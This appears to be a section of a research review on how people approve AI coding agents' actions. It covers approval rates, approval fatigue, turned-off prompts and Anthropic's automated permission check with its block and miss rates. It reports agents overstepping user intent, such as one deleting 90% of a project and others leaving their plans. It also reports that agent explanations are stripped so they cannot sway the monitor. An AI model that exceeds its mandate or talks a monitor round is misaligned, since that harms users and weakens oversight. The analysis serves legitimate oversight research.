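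Developers also rely on shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment likewise assumed that the solution was right once the checks had passed.

Agents that browse the web often provide a record of their steps, which is supposed to help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three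 worked out the correct answer.

In the second study, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so some of this gap may be due to differences in task difficulty.

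For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to its evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record. The reported figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in each case, so the small improvement came entirely from accepting more of the correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

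Preventing an agent's errors may be easier than helping people catch them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions, but it did not improve people's ability to step in to the same extent once such an action was visible.

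### After the first failure

Noticing a failure can make people check again, at least briefly. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. If this pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo the effect of the failure. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty (participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they rightly call it suggestive.

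A Bayesian approver would stay alert for much longer. Suppose they have seen 300 harmless actions and then one harmful one. With a uniform prior, their expected error rate doubles from 0.33% to 0.66%, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so they start reading again. They would need to see another 98 harmless actions for it to fall back below the threshold. Someone who raised their estimate only half as much after the error would reach about 0.5%, and might hardly change their behaviour.

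An approver would do better to consider what kind of error a learned agent has made. An agent that has misread a tilde once may well do so again, so the approver should become much more suspicious of commands that contain a tilde, and perhaps only slightly more suspicious of other commands.

The extra checking after a failure also fits poorly with the worry that a reduced sense of agency makes approvers take more risks. The comparator model implies that an unexpected failure lowers felt control. If lower felt control made people more reckless, these participants should have checked less after a failure, but they seem to have checked better. However, nobody measured their felt control, and participants also learned about the agent from the failure, which could explain the better checking.

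### Separating felt control from a good record

A long clean record can lead to more unread or mistaken approvals in several ways, and only one of them depends on felt control:

| What changes during a long run of successes | Effect on approvals | Needs a change in felt control? |
|---|---|---|
| People believe the agent is more reliable | They expect less harm and skip checks | No |
| People become complacent | They monitor less, especially when busy | No |
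| People come to expect no danger | They demand more evidence before refusing | No |
| Results keep matching predictions | They feel more in control and may become bolder | Yes |

Plausible errors add to the problem at any point in the record, and they don't need a change in felt control either.

To find out whether felt control affects how much risk approvers take, experimenters would have to vary it separately from the agent's record. They could show some approvers 10 harmless actions and others 300. Half of each group could choose between two equally safe versions of each command, which should raise felt control without making the results more predictable. Everyone would then get the same final prompt, with the odds and the possible loss stated plainly.

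The inference from the comparator model would have real support if the longer record made people feel more in control and those given a choice also accepted more of the stated risk. If the longer record increased approvals only when the prompt left people to find the danger themselves, the cause would be trust or poor checking.

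## How people approve AI agent actions in practice

Developers approve nearly every action their AI agents propose, and many turn off the permission prompts. In a test with more than a thousand people, most approved a command that was clearly dangerous. They may have been willing to take a big risk, but they may also have failed to read the command, had nothing to lose, or decided that reading every command took too long.

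### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic published its 97% approval rate for Claude Code commands in August 2026, in an article explaining why an automated check would replace most permission prompts. The company takes the figure as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively, but the rate alone can't show this because most commands are harmless. If 5 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a user who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, almost the same as a user who approves everything without reading. Claude Code users refuse about 30 in 1,000, and some of those refusals probably have nothing to do with danger.

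The approval rate also seems to have risen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93% in March 2026. About five months later it was 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed better commands, or Anthropic may have counted approvals differently.

Claude Code can present a plan before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse individual commands.

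One explanation is that people are more involved in plans. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents work, but they put a lot of effort into drafting and revising plans with them. One developer, whose agent kept misunderstanding the task, wrote the central piece of code and added it to the plan. People who have put this much work into a plan may feel more in control of it, and they have a clear idea of what it should say.

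The low refusal rate for commands would fit the worry about approvers if feeling in control made people more willing to object. However, Anthropic did not measure how involved or in control its users felt, and there are simpler explanations for the difference.

A plan gives users more to object to than a permission prompt does. It describes many steps in ordinary language, and a user can dislike the approach without thinking any step is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that plans also give people much more information than the usual permission prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line.

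Saying no to a plan is also easier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Many of the rejections may therefore be requests for small revisions. Users can also ask for a plan by switching to a special mode, and they probably do so more often for work they already want to examine closely.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people the same dangerous deletion as a step in a plan and as a command, and varying whether those people had helped write the plan. They would also need to count only objections that mentioned the deletion.

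### One dangerous command in a working session

For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

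Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated check, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
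| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

A check that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, so the false alarm rate matters too. In March, Anthropic reported that this check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents.

The table also suggests that having people review commands after the check would add little protection. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything the check let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, since they would have more time for each.

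The most important limitation for the question of risk is that the testers were not working on their own projects. If a command can only damage a disposable test environment, the tester's loss (*L* in the approval model) is close to zero, so approving it unread is worthwhile even if harm is almost certain. Even a tester who read and understood the command had little reason to refuse it. This could make the refusal rate lower than in real work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made testers more careful, which would raise the refusal rate.

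The study also cannot show whether testers' sense of control affected their approvals. Anthropic did not measure or vary that sense of control, and it had no comparison group of people who wrote the commands themselves. It did not ask testers what they thought the command would do, so those who approved it may have missed the danger or may have noticed it and not cared.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that the automated check was safer, and its article does not list the dangerous commands. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment conducted outside the company, also suggests that people allow many actions they should stop. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what the user asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of these actions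 when the agent asked for permission.

### Fewer refusals later in a session

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, barely higher than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The automated check blocked about the same share of commands however long the session had lasted.

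Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the tendency to stop paying close attention after approving many actions. A possible cause is habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Permission prompts are easy to habituate to because they look much the same each time and approving them usually does no harm. Wu and colleagues cite research that found people pay less attention to other kinds of warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

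Habituation also explains why refusals fell during a session. The low stakes may explain why so few testers refused overall, but they do not readily explain the decline, because the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late, and these may have been different kinds of people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, and so is more likely to have answered 50 before the dangerous one appears. Suppose quick clickers refuse 5% of dangerous commands and careful readers refuse 20%, however many prompts they have already answered. If the late group had a larger share of quick clickers, its refusal rate would be lower even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

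Testers may also have overlooked the danger because they had become tired, or because a run of harmless commands had convinced them that reading each one was a waste of time. Becoming more willing to take risks could produce the same decline, but testers would then have to recognise the command as dangerous and approve it anyway.

Changing how the prompt looks could help distinguish these explanations. If refusals rose again when the dangerous command appeared in an unfamiliar format, habituation would be the likely cause of the earlier drop. A new format should make little difference to people who had read the command and did not mind the danger.

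### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file that the user could easily restore scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

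Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is observational, because the automated check was not yet the default and the people who used it had chosen it. In March, Anthropic had told users that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for work where mistakes do the most damage. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if both methods caught the same share of dangerous commands.

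The way the sessions were selected could also explain some or all of the difference. Suppose serious harm occurs in 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 6 of every 10,000 sessions with the automated check. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions, including all 6 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged manual sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 250 of the sessions with the automated check, again including all 6 harmful ones, the rate is 2.4%, even though the check prevented no harm.

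Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may not have produced a prompt. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval, and Claude Code disables the broadest of these rules when the automated check is on. The comparison may therefore reflect these rules as much as how well people review commands.

### Turning off the prompts

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point skipped all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

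These users give up some safety to save time. They got no prompt, so they neither knowingly approved a particular dangerous command nor overlooked one they were shown.

The trade gives up less safety than it seems to if the user would have clicked through the prompts anyway. For example, if a session brings 300 prompts, and one session in 50 contains a dangerous command whose damage would take 10,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss without review is 200 minutes per session. Someone who spends five seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, uses 25 minutes to save an expected 27. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each and catches 90% uses 100 minutes to save 180. With these invented numbers, careful review saves a net 80 minutes per session, while quick review saves only about two.

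User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. These include the 80 with automatic approval and the 31 with uninformative prompts, so at least six involved both. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had accepted some risk, but presumably not the risk of losing most of the project.

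Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involved data that nobody could fully recover. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to complain in public about data they lost for good than about a file they restored in a minute. The reports also cannot show whether automatic approval does more harm than good, because they leave out all the sessions in which it saved time and did no damage.

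Knowing about the danger does not seem to stop developers from approving agent actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others.

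The developers who knew about incidents were not more careful, which suggests that ignorance is not the main reason for careless approval. But people who approve actions freely have more chances to experience incidents, so their carelessness could explain why they knew about them. Careful code review may also give developers a false sense of protection, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

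Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A developer who is tired or behind schedule may approve the same command ten times and still not want the agent to run it without asking. If the developer hurriedly clicks an option such as "don't ask again", that one click can approve future uses of the command too.

Writing the rules more deliberately may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, rules that people wrote themselves stopped fewer excessive actions than approving each action or using an automated check. People struggle to foresee everything an agent might do, and if a rule tells the agent to ask, they have to respond to approval prompts again.

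People may keep supervising an agent after they turn off prompts. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have found it more useful to watch for trouble than to answer every prompt. Interrupting can stop an agent that has misunderstood a task, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes everything in a second.

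### Developers who feel they have little control

Few records of agent use touch on felt control, but in interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, several developers said they had little control over how their agents worked. This fits the claim that delegation lowers felt control, although the researchers did not compare these developers with people working without agents.

Some of the developers tried to regain control in advance by listing things the agent must never delete, dividing the work into small pieces, or running the agent in an isolated environment. Others kept the default settings. One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on them to know what the code did. These precautions would be surprising if feeling less in control generally made people bolder, but 17 interviews are too few to establish a general tendency.

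How much the developers checked depended partly on how much they could lose. Several let their agents work freely on prototypes, including one who needed only a demonstration and did not care how the program worked internally. They were more careful with programs that many other systems depended on. In the approval model, this is a response to *L*, the size of the loss, and does not require a change in the developers' sense of control or willingness to take risks.

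Other shortcuts exposed the developers to dangers they might not notice. Some reviewed the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming it had followed the plan. One explained, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from a good plan, and the result may not show that it deleted something along the way. Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were using an unfamiliar library or programming language, which is when they were least able to tell whether it was right.

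### Wanting the final say

People who skip prompts may still want agents to ask them about certain actions. For example, some students regretted that OpenClaw had acted without showing them first, which Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret". In the task where the agent emailed a professor, all 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part.

One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a final review. The student might have wanted to add or remove something after seeing the draft. Asking an agent to send an email that hasn't been written yet is different from approving the finished text, so it is consistent to want both.

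The students did not want the agent to ask about everything. When asked how much they wanted it to check with them before acting, they gave an average rating of 2.40 out of 5 for finding which version of an assignment was ready to submit, compared with 4.65 for the email. A mistake with the assignment could have been more serious, but the students could check the agent's answer before submitting anything themselves, while they couldn't take back an email that had already reached someone else.

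Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in a larger survey. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, they asked 289 US adults about tasks such as booking travel and managing money. In their written answers, people often wanted agents to do much of the work but wanted to keep some oversight or the final decision themselves.

These preferences show that people value control, but they don't show that people would use it well. The students never had to answer 50 prompts in a row, and the survey respondents answered questions about imagined agents. Someone who wants to approve every outgoing email might barely be reading them by the fiftieth.

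What people do when they have a choice may be more informative. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 students 16 tasks in a program for managing users and posts. One group worked by hand, one could use an AI assistant if they wished, and one had instructions to use the assistant as much as possible. The researchers expected students to rely on the assistant less for riskier operations. In the two groups that had the assistant, the average number of messages sent to it was:

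| Operation | Messages per task |
|---|---|
| Reading a record | 0.39 |
| Deleting a record | 0.39 |
| Creating a record | 0.35 |
| Changing a record | 0.25 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). About half of the variation in messages came from differences between people, some of whom used the assistant for many tasks and others for none.

Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages doesn't show whether an instruction was careful or careless. The students were also assigned the deletions, and the records did not belong to them. The only danger was that the assistant would delete the wrong record, which would have done the students little harm. The study does suggest that some people habitually delegate more than others, so a researcher who compared the approvals of frequent and infrequent users of agents could mistake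 a difference in personality or habit for an effect of felt control.

### Which findings involve risk-taking

A person takes a risk with a command, in the strict sense, only if they recognise the danger and approve anyway. The findings sort as follows:

| Finding | Most likely explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve 97% of prompts | Impossible to tell | Most of the commands are harmless |
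| Most testers approved a dangerous command | Unnoticed risk | Some may have noticed but had nothing to lose |
| Testers refused less often after 50 prompts | Unnoticed risk | Early and late testers may have differed |
| Users turn off prompts or write broad rules | Trade of safety for time | Some may not realise how much they have allowed |
| Careful code reviewers approve actions without a close look | Trade of safety for time | Some may do it from habit |
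| Prompts did not explain what commands would do | Unnoticed risk | Public reports are not a representative sample |
| Developers supervise prototypes loosely | Trade of safety for time | There may be little safety to give up |
| Developers assume that agents follow their plans | Unnoticed risk | Some may know that agents can depart from them |
| Students delegated deletions as readily as other tasks | Impossible to tell | The records were not their own |

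The rejected plans and delegation regret do not belong in the table because they concern people who objected to what an agent had done or proposed. The higher rate of harm in manual sessions doesn't belong there either, since it is unclear whether anyone saw a prompt before the harm.

None of these findings is a clear case of risk-taking in the strict sense. Some testers may have knowingly approved the dangerous command, but the study did not record what they understood. Turning off prompts comes closest, because users accept a higher chance of loss to save time. But someone who felt fully in control would have just as much practical reason to avoid hundreds of prompts.

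### Automated checks as the default

Many users no longer see most of these prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October, it began extending the change to most of its other Claude apps. In current versions of Claude Code, the check is on by default for all plans when an interactive session starts in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review.

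The check allows most actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for particular actions.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous action approved. Human approvers do see these explanations, which can falsely reassure them.

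In Anthropic's March test, the check still missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) might not have meant that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

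With the automated check on, users approve fewer actions and watch more of them, and each decision they still make covers more actions. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option is normally to approve it and turn on the check. A developer who selects this option authorises a series of actions with one click and may not see another prompt until the work is finished.
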